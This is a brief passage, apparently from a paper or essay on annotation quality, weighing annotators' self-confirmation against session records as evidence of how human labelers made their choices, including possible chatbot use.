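Asking the annotators to confirm their old choices would add little, because people in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they had never made. Session records are better evidence. They can show whether an annotator had both answers open for seven minutes or two seconds, and sometimes that she pasted them into another program. However, they cannot show that she read the answers, and they do not capture a worker's use of a chatbot on her phone.
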